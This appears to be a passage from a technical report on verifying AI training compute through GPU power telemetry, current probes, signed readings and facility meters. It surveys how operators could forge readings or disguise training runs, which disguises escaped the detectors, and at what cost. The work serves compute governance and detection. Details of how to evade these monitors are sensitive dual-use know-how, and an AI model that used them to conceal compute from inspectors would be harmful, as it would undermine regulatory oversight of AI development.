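|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

In the first pair, the two runs used 1,279 and 1,291 joules, a difference of less than 1%, although one contained 35,000 covert matrix multiplications. In the last pair, the operator hid almost twice as much work as it declared. The formula allows 0.72 at that point, so the demonstration used more than half of that.

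The true limit for this GPU therefore lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, though both bounds have caveats. The demonstration is weak evidence about useful work, because its covert operations used only 0.54 picojoules each, about the same as multiplying zeros, and a real training job cannot choose such low-energy inputs at will. The upper bound could also be too low. The team was not allowed to change the GPU's clock speed, and an operator who could would also change the voltage, which the team estimates could alone vary the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

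An ordinary training run at 40% model FLOP utilization seems to lie almost exactly at the verifier's worst case of h = 0.42. In practice, though, the operator would have to finish that run in less than half its usual time to make room for the covert work. Even the team's simple matrix multiplications were too slow for this. The dishonest schedule no longer fit in the period once h exceeded about 0.24, where the bound is 0.77. A verifier who can tell how long the declared work took, for example from its iteration cadence, could rule out more than one who looks only at energy.

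### How extra knowledge lowers the bound

The verifier can narrow the range by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the covert work. The table lists the steps Kimpson and colleagues consider. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Effect on the inputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit format | Declared cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
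| The clock speed and memory use are known | Not measured | Not calculated |
| A repeat of the declared work shows what it costs | Uncertainty in declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Covert work resembles the tested transformer layers | Covert cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The GPU is never cold during the period | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Even the first step of the estimate requires proof of the number format, which a power reading cannot provide. Without that proof, the energy used per declared operation could vary by a factor of 25.

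Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, but no verifier can reliably determine the clock speed today. A BMC that reported the current clock would help only if the verifier could trust the report. An antenna near the rack might pick up the clock frequency, but nobody has a system ready for use.

Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own GPUs makes the largest absolute difference. The verifier would see the real input values, so the operator could no longer pass off low-energy work as high-energy work. The 0.05 picojoules allow for differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. That allowance is an assumption, although measurements on three more A100s came within 2% to 3% of those on the first. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might be realistic for hardware from another manufacturer, the bound would be 0.54. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating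 the work would achieve very little and the bound would stay near 1, because the operator may have run the work at another voltage.

Multiplying zeros takes little energy but is useless as covert work, so Kimpson and colleagues measured an 8-bit version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, as it processed real text. In the two configurations they tried, an operation used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules, at least about five times as much as an operation on zeros. An operator with a fixed amount of spare energy could therefore hide at most about a fifth as many operations.

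This assumption has a large effect on the bound even without the repeat. If the energy figure for declared work stays between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules and only the figure for covert work rises to 2.53, the formula gives a bound of about 0.40. But the verifier can't check the assumption, because covert work is undeclared by definition. The assumption also rests on one layer of one model, and an operator might find useful calculations that use less energy.

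The last step excludes the reading from a cold GPU, because a GPU that has been working throughout the period cannot be cold. Overhead then accounts for about 70% of what remains. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, leaving only the meter's error, the bound would fall to 0.030.

The verifier could instead assume that the covert work is in 16-bit format. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for frontier models, since they do not expect anyone to try training one in 8-bit integers. The bound would then be 0.66 without the repeat and 0.23 with it. They do not combine this assumption with the one about transformer layers, because they measured those layers only in 8-bit form.

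### What this means for a threshold

A fraction of a large cluster's capacity can still be many operations. In 179 days, 16,384 A100s could perform at most 7.9 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format. If the limits for one card applied to every card, the operator could hide the following amounts.

| Limit per GPU | Hidden operations |
|---|---|
| 1.16 (format known) | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 3.2 × 10^25 |
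| 0.34 (declared work repeated) | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 0.059 (all conditions met) | 4.7 × 10^24 |

Only the last amount is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a facility twice the size, or one observed for twice as long, could hide nearly 10^25 FLOP. This is a rough illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues do not calculate a limit for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to divide the work among machines. Readings from each GPU's BMC would at least let a verifier apply the limit to each card, which a building meter does not allow.

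Energy readings are more useful for GPUs that are supposed to be idle. When h is zero, the bound is b, which is 0.26 for the A100, or about 0.05 if covert operations use as much energy as those in the transformer layers. A large training job on these GPUs would draw noticeably more power than an idle GPU should.

For small facilities, a verifier can avoid estimating energy by assuming that every GPU runs at its peak rate. At its 8-bit peak, an H100 would need 1.4 million GPU-hours to perform 10^25 operations, so a site with fewer than 650 H100s cannot reach that threshold in 90 days. At 40% utilization in 16-bit format, reaching it in 90 days would take about 3,250 H100s. Between those two sizes, whether a site could reach the threshold depends on the format and utilization, and an inspector would need the developer's records to tell.

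Larger sites also need a check that the declared work took place. If the operator can invent a declared job, it can use all of that job's energy for something else, and the limits above no longer apply. Shavit's proposal is meant to provide this check through weight snapshots and training records. Power readings could then help limit how much computation the records leave out.

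## Forged readings and independent sensors

All the estimates so far assume the readings are genuine. An operator that can change the readings could replay those of an ordinary inference service while the GPUs train a model, without having to disguise the training run itself. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier would not help against this, because the data it received would look normal. An inspector therefore needs to know who could alter a reading on its way from the sensor, and needs a source of information which that party does not control.

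### Who could change a reading

| Party | What it controls | Readings it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | Its own programs, and often the GPU driver in its virtual machine | In-band readings from inside that virtual machine |
| Host administrator | The operating system, the driver and the software that divides a machine among tenants | All in-band readings |
| BMC administrator | The BMC's firmware, accounts and network settings | Everything that passes through the BMC, including power-supply readings |
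| Anyone who can change the GPU's firmware | The program that turns the sensor's signal into a number | Both in-band and out-of-band readings |

A person who can open the server could also tamper with the sensor, and every later step would then pass on the wrong number unchanged.

The GPU's firmware matters most, because both in-band and out-of-band readings come from it. An operator cannot easily replace it, since manufacturers sign their firmware and keep the code closed. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters without replacing the firmware. If the BMC reads the same counters, bypassing the host may not help.

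In a rented cloud, the tenant cannot reach the BMC, so out-of-band readings give the provider more reliable data. Rahman and Tajdari add that regulators need this reliability from every provider. If a developer splits a run among several clouds, a regulator can add up the parts only if each provider recognizes the training on its own machines.

The advantage disappears when the operator is the party under inspection, because the operator administers the BMC. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold against such an operator only if the hardware prevents the operator from switching off or altering the counters and keeps invented data out of the verifier's collection system. Software on the machine cannot guarantee either, because the operator controls it.

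### The safeguards that a reading needs

Rahman and Tajdari describe the requirements for such hardware. The monitoring program must read the counters from a place that the operator's software cannot alter. The GPU must sign each reading in a way that shows it is fresh. The verifier must be able to check the monitoring software, so that nobody can swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

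In outline, signing would start with the verifier sending the GPU a random number, called a nonce. The GPU would combine the nonce with its power reading and the time, then sign the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The verifier would check the signature with the matching public key. The signature would not match if anyone had changed the reading on the way, and an old recording would contain the wrong nonce.

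With signed readings, the verifier would not have to trust the BMC. The BMC could still delay or withhold a message, but the verifier would notice if it altered one. The verifier could also run the classifier on its own computers, which would leave less software to check at the operator's site.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes secure meters inside the chip. AI chips already have performance counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic, but users can reset them. A secure meter would count the same things and allow a reset only under agreed conditions, such as the renewal of a license. Counting operations directly would also solve much of the problem of estimating compute from energy.

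A signature protects a reading only after the chip has signed it. O'Gara and colleagues note that a secure signing module can work perfectly and still produce a worthless result if its input is corrupt. If someone tampered with the power sensor, the GPU would put a valid signature on a false reading.

### What current servers can sign

Current servers do provide signed and fresh "measurements", but these are usually hashes of firmware rather than sensor readings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.

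Servers exchange these measurements through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from DMTF, which also publishes Redfish and MCTP. The BMC first requests a device's certificate, then sends a challenge that only the holder of the matching secret key can answer, and finally requests the firmware measurements. Blocker and colleagues would require every accelerator to sign its measurements and take new ones for each request. The BMC can repeat the check as often as needed.

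SPDM is well established. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4.0 of the core document, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made the specifications an international standard.

But power and temperature travel separately, as ordinary sensor messages, and Blocker and colleagues do not require a signature on them. NVIDIA's public lists also focus on firmware and configuration. For network cards, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes firmware hashes, version numbers, the hardware configuration and whether debugging is enabled. *GPU Claims* has similar entries for GPUs, along with a nonce. No public document appears to show an NVIDIA GPU signing a power reading.

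Verified firmware still makes the readings somewhat more credible. Some NVIDIA systems have separate security chips that measure the firmware of the BMC and other components, and NVIDIA publishes the expected values. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how a remote client can request such checks on BlueField network processors. If the GPU and the BMC both run firmware that an inspector has examined, neither is likely to report fabricated readings. An operator that builds its own version of OpenBMC would have to let the inspector audit the code and reproduce the firmware's hash.

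According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), attestation covers the software loaded at launch, so it may not reveal a later intrusion. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys, and that a valid attestation does not show where the machine is. A discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware but that the check does not directly cover the driver on the host. In-band readings taken through NVML depend on that driver.

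SPDM can also set up an encrypted session between two devices. DMTF (2025) released new specifications for such sessions over MCTP, and for checking whether a requester has permission to use a protected function. A session would protect sensor messages from tampering on the wires between the GPU and the BMC. But the BMC would decrypt the messages, and its administrator could then change the values. The session would have to extend to the verifier to prevent this.

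Confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while a processor or GPU is working on it, does not solve the problem either. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of processors, and that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its GPU version is meant to resist. These protections mainly guard a customer's secrets from a cloud provider, but an operator under inspection owns the hardware and can have unsupervised access to it for months.

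O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider tamper-proofing essential. Seals, cameras and inspections would help, but an inspector can examine only a limited amount. A sealed enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would be stronger. But engineers have mostly built such enclosures for small, low-power devices, and one for an AI chip has to let out hundreds of watts of heat.

### Testing a GPU by giving it work

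Monfared and colleagues propose tests in which the verifier sends the GPU a calculation and times the answer, without relying on counters. A GPU that is busy with something else should respond late.

One type of test is a puzzle that the GPU can solve only by trial and error. If one try in 2^24 succeeds, the GPU needs about 17 million tries on average, but the verifier can check the answer with a single calculation. An NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller GPU, took longer to answer when it was also running a small language model, and longer still with a larger one. Other tests use matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores, or long chains of steps that the GPU cannot perform in parallel.

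Another test checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills part of it with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that needs all of that data. An operator that had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model would have to fetch it back. The extra delay is about

ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the amount of data and B the speed of the link. For 60 gigabytes and a PCIe link that carries 60 gigabytes a second, the delay is about one second. An H100 would read the same data from its own memory in about 0.02 seconds.

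These tests take computing time and power away from the GPU's normal work. They show only that a GPU is busy, not that it is training, and Monfared and colleagues present them as indicators, not proof. They could still complement a BMC. If the BMC reported idle power for a GPU that kept responding late to the tests, the inspector would have good reason to doubt the reading.

### Comparing one meter with another

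Electricity passes through several places where someone can measure it. The power supplies of a server report what they deliver, a rack's distribution units measure the servers connected to them, and a meter at the facility's feed measures the whole site. For one server, the readings should satisfy

server power ≈ (sum of GPU power + power of everything else) / efficiency of the power supplies

Suppose one of eight GPUs draws 600 watts while the BMC reports an idle 70. The server then draws at least 530 watts more than its readings explain. If each GPU sensor has an error of 5%, or 30 watts, the errors of eight sensors add up to about 85 watts if they are independent and 240 if they are all in the same direction. The false reading should therefore stand out if the inspector knows how much power the rest of the server uses, but that amount can vary by hundreds of watts. In the measurements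 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a stress test that loaded the main processors as well as the GPUs drew 460 watts more than one that loaded only the GPUs.

The same false reading is much harder to detect with a meter that covers the whole site. A site with 10,000 GPUs at 600 watts each uses 6 megawatts for the GPUs alone. On Summit, with no forgery involved, the sum of the server readings differed from the switchboard meters by 11% on average. An 11% gap at this site would be 660 kilowatts, enough to mask more than 1,200 GPUs whose readings were each 530 watts too low. Even if careful calibration reduced the error to 1%, it could still mask about 110.

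Changes in power may be easier to compare than levels, as they were on Summit. If 1,000 GPUs were secretly training in step and each GPU's power draw swung by 300 watts, a fast enough meter at the feed would record a 300-kilowatt swing that was missing from the BMC data.

The inspector also has to consider who controls each meter. A server's power-supply readings usually pass through the same BMC as its GPU readings, so an administrator who falsifies one set can adjust the other to match. Rack meters normally report to the operator's monitoring system. The electricity company's meter is probably the hardest for the operator to influence, but it is the furthest from the GPUs.

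A mismatch between out-of-band readings and independent sensors can mean that at least one reading is wrong or that equipment missing from the inventory is drawing power. Faulty sensors, different averaging periods and inaccurate clocks can also cause mismatches, so a mismatch does not show that anyone has trained a model. A match does not prove that the readings are genuine, because false values can add up to the correct total.

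No published study appears to have tested whether a second meter would expose forged BMC readings. Rahman and Tajdari recommend monitoring at several levels because an operator would have to falsify the readings at every level at once. They compared a desktop GPU's readings with those from a smart plug, but none of the readings were falsified.

### A probe around the power cable

A verifier can also bring its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around a cable. Changes in the cable's current induce a voltage in the loop, so the verifier doesn't have to cut the cable or rely on the GPU's own readings.

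They put the coil around the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL and made five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update. Ten runs of each combination gave 680 recordings, and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU, brought the total to 930.

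The classifier used two random forests, one to separate AI work from everything else and one to separate training from inference. Their 30 inputs mostly described the frequencies in the current and did not depend on its overall strength. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on language models absent from its training data, it classified 97% of recordings correctly.

The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because the current briefly becomes quieter and its frequencies change. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a large run with longer iterations might contain none.

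The classifier did almost as well after the team reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 samples a second. Most of the useful information lay below 20,000 Hz, which that rate can just capture. However, this rate is still almost 6,000 times the rate at which NVIDIA's management software updates its priority sensors, so the result is not evidence that a BMC's readings would suffice.

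### Checking a GPU against its declared work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of training, preferably including the disguises an operator might use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tried a different approach, in which the operator declares what a GPU will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and a program later flags anything that looks different from the recording.

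He used the same type of GPU and probe, sampling about 200,000 times a second. He recorded 62 runs and 23.4 hours of current over several days. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

The program describes each five-second window with 25 numbers and scores it with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random. A window that differs from the rest ends up alone after only a few splits and receives a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work only. He set the threshold so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it.

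The program flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise that were not used to develop it. On a separate test day, it also flagged 0.6% of windows with token generation and 0.1% of idle windows.

For continuous monitoring, the program checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five were suspicious. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson counted 47 episodes as detected because an alarm was already active when they began.

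The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on working GPUs, because the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarm in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate on a working GPU could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 1.5 million a day across 10,000 GPUs.

An alarm also means only that the work did not match the declaration. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A conventional classifier fitted to the same GPU raised no alarms during those programs and also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of declared inference. Kimpson compares an alarm from his method to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

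### The reference recording

Kimpson's method depends on recordings of declared work, which he calls the reference. The effect of an omission depends on what is missing. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so that omission would be obvious.

Other mistakes give no visible sign that the monitor is failing. When Kimpson added idle recordings to the set that determines the threshold but not to the set that the forest learns from, the idle windows' high scores raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training during the reference recording had a similar effect, in some cases even when it made up only a few percent of the recording.

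The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and make sure no training takes place during it. It should also run known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But a monitor that detects ordinary training may still miss training hidden beside inference, which is harder to recognize.

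One recording session isn't enough either. With references from a few minutes on a single day, the detector flagged 29% of token generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of users would also have much more to record than Kimpson did. He did not test how the method scales or how it performs against an operator that adapts its methods to the detector.

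### What probes cost and what they leave open

A verifier needs physical access to every GPU it monitors this way. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would probably have to be on site continuously, and the probes would need their own protection against tampering. The H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but GPUs on eight-GPU baseboards receive current through the board, so the verifier would have to find another place to measure it.

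The recordings are also large, at about 35 gigabytes a day for one GPU with Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per sample. A small computer beside each probe could reduce every window to its 25 numbers and discard the rest. This would also ease a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models and the text that users entered, so an operator could reasonably object to fast recordings. A BMC's slow power readings reveal much less.

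Neither study compared the probe with a BMC. The coil does not respond to steady current, so it cannot confirm that a reported 600 watts is correct or supply the energy total for a compute estimate. It could show when the load changed, and a verifier could compare those times with the BMC's readings. With a sensor that also measured steady current and voltage, the verifier could check the power figure directly.

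Researchers could try using BMC readings to compare current work with a declaration, since the comparison doesn't depend on the probe. They would have far less data, because a reading every 150 milliseconds gives about 33 values in five seconds, while one of Kimpson's windows contains a million samples. If the operator could falsify the BMC's readings, it could also falsify the reference.

Probing only a sample of GPUs would reduce the cost. If a covert run used 1,000 of a site's 10,000 GPUs, 30 randomly placed probes would have a 96% chance of measuring at least one of them. But a coil around a cable is easy to see, and the operator could keep the run off GPUs that had one. To prevent that, the verifier would need to hide the probes, move them without notice, or install so many that too few GPUs were left for a large run.

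## Disguising training and what it costs

An inspector with genuine readings can still miss a training run if its power draw no longer looks like training. An operator might do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. The regular power swings that detectors use to identify training also strain the electricity grid, so data centers increasingly smooth them out. Real clusters already use this smoothing, and it appears to add far less overhead than any deliberate disguise researchers have evaluated.

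### Smoothing for the grid

*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that limit how much a data center's power may swing, with limits that in some cases depend on the frequency of the swings. Choukse and colleagues examined ways to reduce the swings through software, the GPU and the building's electrical equipment, and recommend combining them. An operator that smooths its power draw this way may have nothing to hide, so a flat power curve is not evidence of concealment.

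The mildest measure is a power cap, which limits how much a GPU may draw. Meta's GB200s can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Ardestani and colleagues limited them to 1,020. A cap lowers the peaks but not the dips, because GPUs that are waiting for one another already draw less than the limit. If power dipped to 300 watts in each cycle, this cap would reduce the swing by a fifth, from 900 to 720 watts. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues' data-center detector worked almost as well after a filter removed half of the swing, so a cap alone should not hide much.

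Power caps could even help an inspector. Ardestani and colleagues observed that lowering the cap on one host in a training job also reduced the power draw of the other hosts, which had to wait for it. With readings from every BMC, an inspector could use such events to work out which servers share a job, though nobody appears to have tried this.

Operators can also choose a power profile for each kind of work. NVIDIA's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles* reports power savings of up to 15% on the B200 with at most 3% less performance. The training profiles save 5% of a data center's power and slow the work by 1%. A profile changes the power level but should leave the training cycle in place, so it mainly affects classifiers that rely on power levels and compute estimates that rely on energy.

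GPUs can also smooth their own power. NVIDIA's GB200 has programmable ramp rates that limit how fast power changes, a minimum power level, and a timer that delays the drop in power when work stops. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) also mentions a "power burner" mode that manages the fall in power at the end of a job. This smoothing happens inside the GPU, so its own sensor should record the smoothed curve.

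Filler work, the needless calculations that keep power up during pauses in training, has a similar effect. Meta's version runs all the time, backs off when it interferes with training, and can draw nearly 800 watts on a GB200. It eliminated the training pulses on one of Meta's clusters, and Ardestani and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 3%. Their evidence that the pulses disappeared is a power graph, and they did not run a detector on the data, so a faint rhythm may have survived. Oracle reports a negligible slowdown from its own filler program, although the power curve it published comes from a synthetic workload.

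The larger drawback of filler may be the extra energy it uses. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 80% of each cycle and 400 watts for the rest, or 880 watts on average. Filling every dip would raise the average to 1,000 watts, an increase of 14%. An inspector who estimated compute from energy would overestimate it by the same proportion.

Batteries and capacitors smooth power draw by charging during the dips and discharging during the peaks, without changing what the GPUs do. The rack power supply proposed in *EasyRider* stretches millisecond changes in power over thirty seconds or more, which would hide most of a one-second cycle from a meter outside the rack. The power supply requires no changes to the training software or GPU firmware.

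Capacitors tolerate constant charging and discharging but store too little energy to supply power for minutes. Batteries store more but wear out faster under repeated use, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling large batteries to smooth training loads as an open problem. Software has limits too, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026) treats it only as a supplement to other measures.

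*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes a scheduler that avoids the need for storage by delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks do not coincide. This could work well in a building with several similar jobs, but it would do little to smooth a single run that occupies most of the site.

The table shows what each measure should remove from the signal, judging by where it acts.

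| Measure | GPU reading | Server's total power | Meter at the grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cap | Lower peaks, same dips | Lower peaks, same dips | Slightly smaller swing |
| Power profile | Different level, same rhythm | Different level, same rhythm | Different level, same rhythm |
| Smoothing inside the GPU | Slower changes, shallower dips | Slower changes, shallower dips | Smaller swing |
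| Filler work | Dips mostly or entirely gone | Dips mostly or entirely gone | Swing mostly or entirely gone |
| Capacitors in the server | Unchanged | Fast changes reduced | Fast changes reduced |
| Storage in the rack or building | Unchanged | Unchanged | Swing reduced or gone |
| Staggered job starts | Unchanged | Unchanged | Swings of separate jobs partly cancel |

A BMC that reads the GPUs can therefore record a training cycle that storage hides from a building meter. An inspector without BMC readings could follow Kimpson and colleagues' suggestion and place a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same cadence as the training cycle it flattens.

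Filler work is a bigger problem for a BMC because it changes the GPU's actual power draw. But filler calculations exchange no gradients, so the training run's network traffic would remain, and the byte counters on some network cards might still show bursts in every cycle.

### Deliberate disguise

An operator that wants to hide training can mix it with other work, slow it down or make its timing irregular. Three studies tested such disguises, using in-band telemetry, an external current probe and a simulated facility meter.

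Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and refitted it with the new examples. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar kind of disguise, they also fitted it to ordinary work and 19 of the families and tested it on the remaining one.

Mean accuracy was 95.2% across the 18 families that they designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. For the other two families, the evader had full access to an earlier version of the classifier. Accuracy on these was 87% and 43%, which lowers the overall mean to 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote the mean as 98.2%, but that is the classifier's accuracy on the whole data set.)

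The classifier needed examples of disguise to do this well. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it only to ordinary work, it recognized some families of disguise every time but missed one every time. Once they included examples of a family in the fitting data, it recognized that family in every test.

A BMC version would probably do worse. Rahman and Tajdari credit three kinds of feature with the hardest single-GPU detections, and all but cumulative energy depend on memory readings.

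A BMC that reports total server power could help expose disguises that keep the main processor busy. In the team's smart-plug measurements, some disguises used 180 to 230 watts beyond the GPU's own reading for this reason, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary work. The same excess would be harder to notice in an eight-GPU server, where the power of the other components varies more.

When training used several GPUs in one machine, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when that family of disguise was left out of the data used to fit the classifier. This is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs. However, there were only four such families, and they were closely related, so the fitting data still included disguises similar to the one left out.

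It is also unclear which signals the classifier used. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to NVLink traffic, but that was not among the nine counters they recorded. The classifier may have used the in-band PCIe counters or the effect of communication on power.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on the same 17 language models. Their detector caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, although it was not trained on any examples of the disguise being tested. For the fourth, which hides light fine-tuning among inference, the 95% interval for the detection rate was 48% to 88%.

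They then added a rule that checks for the brief dip in current during the optimizer update, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. They wrote the rule after seeing which disguise escaped and have not tested it on a new one. The rule also uses half-millisecond averages of the current, hundreds of times finer than a reading every 150 milliseconds, so the improvement does not carry over to a BMC.

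The table compares the results by class of disguise. The first two studies give rates for a form of disguise that was not in the detector's training data. Kimpson and colleagues' detector does not learn from examples of training or disguise, and their rates are for five-minute recordings.

| Class | Study | Detection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing with other work | Rahman and Tajdari | 87–100%, or 43–87% with access to the classifier | None given |
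| Mixing with other work | Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for two forms; 48–88% for a third, or at least 98% with the added rule | 28–69% of throughput |
| Mixing with other work | Kimpson and colleagues | 100% | None given |
| Slowing down | Rahman and Tajdari | 59–98% | None given |
| Slowing down | Gargiulo and Kulp | 100% | 39–42% of throughput |
| Irregular timing | Rahman and Tajdari | 80–100% | None given |
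| Irregular timing | Kimpson and colleagues | At least 76% for most forms; 45% and 27% for the two strongest | 93–267% more compute for the two strongest |

### A full day in front of the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training, in 46 settings, against a simulated facility meter. Their detector identified training in at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the settings. Simpler tests that rely on a steady frequency did far worse, missing up to 88% of recordings, in one case with a disguise that did not slow training. A set of BMCs could replace the facility meter only if their readings were fast and their clocks accurate.

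Two forms of irregular timing were the main threat to the better detector, hiding 55% and 73% of five-minute recordings from it. A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the team also simulated 200 day-long runs with each form and applied its rule for combining successive recordings.

| Recordings missed | Runs caught in one hour | Runs caught in six hours | Runs caught in a day | Extra compute for the same result |
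|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

Watching for longer might not catch the remaining 13%, because for 25 of those 26 runs the evidence did not grow on average from one recording to the next. The 87% is also an average over runs with different cadences, so an operator that could choose its cadence might escape detection more often.

The detector can be improved somewhat. In a fresh set of recordings, a version that adds up the evidence from all possible frequency paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of the two strongest forms of disguise from 45% to 61% and from 28% to 36%, though the disguises kept most of their effect.

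### The price of concealment

Gargiulo and Kulp measured throughput losses of 28% to 69% in tests on four models. With losses in that range, a run needs about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours to process the same data.

The two strongest strategies against the facility meter keep the GPUs processing data as fast as usual, but the model learns less from it. Kimpson and colleagues tested both by training a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The disguised runs needed 93% and 267% more compute than an undisguised run to reach the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. After the team tuned the training settings separately for the disguised and undisguised runs, the 93% figure fell to 81%.

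These figures may not apply to large models. A standard theory of training efficiency predicted 163% more compute in the case where the team measured 267% more, so the extra compute is hard to predict even for a tiny model. An operator with more time to experiment might also find a schedule that needs less compute.

If the 93% did apply, the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run would grow from 70 million to 135 million GPU-hours and take 345 days instead of 179 on the same 16,384 H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra GPU-hours would cost about $130 million. A company with competitors would find the delay hard to accept, and Oracle considers even a 5% slowdown too expensive on a run that lasts hundreds of days. A government that valued secrecy enough might accept both the delay and the cost.

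Concealment can also make a run easier to catch. The run lasts longer or occupies more GPUs, so the inspector has more to observe. If the disguise works by making learning less efficient, the extra operations are also training compute. With the 93% penalty, a model that would normally take 6 × 10^24 FLOP would need almost 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU's threshold.

These penalties apply only to an operator that reshapes the training schedule. Smoothing carries a much smaller penalty, since Meta's filler program slowed training by less than 3% and storage need not slow it at all. Storage also brings costs for power electronics, wear and lost energy, but an operator may have to pay them anyway to satisfy the grid company.

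Kimpson and colleagues simulated one strategy that partly fills the dips in power, and their detector found every run in every setting they tried. Meta's result on a real cluster suggests that filler can remove much more of the signal than it did in that simulation. Such smoothing is the least expensive form of masking, but nobody appears to have run a training detector on power data from a cluster that uses it.

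### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when training uses many GPUs. Training needs a backward pass that inference does not, and any disguise has to hide that extra work or spread it out. The GPUs in a large run also have to communicate with each other, which gives a detector more to look for. Because large runs last for weeks, a detector that misses the training in most short recordings may still catch the run.

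The experiments support this for the disguises they tested, but only at a small scale. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight in one machine, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated the data center. Large runs would probably show stronger communication patterns than a single GPU does, which would help the defender. Large runs would also operate alongside many other services, a condition none of the studies recorded at a real site. Rahman and Tajdari call disguise uneconomic at frontier scale, but they measured no slowdown for their own disguises.

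Averages also overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The mean detection rate of 95.2% gives every family of disguise equal weight, but a real operator would choose the one that works best. In the same study, the detection rate for the family hardest to detect was 43%.

Even a 43% detection rate could be enough if the detections were spread over time. At that rate, an inspector would expect about 52 flags among the 120 half-minute windows in an hour, compared with about four from permitted work at a 3% false-alarm rate. But waiting longer would not help if the classifier missed the same programs every time. Rahman and Tajdari tested only three variants of this family, too few to tell whether it does.

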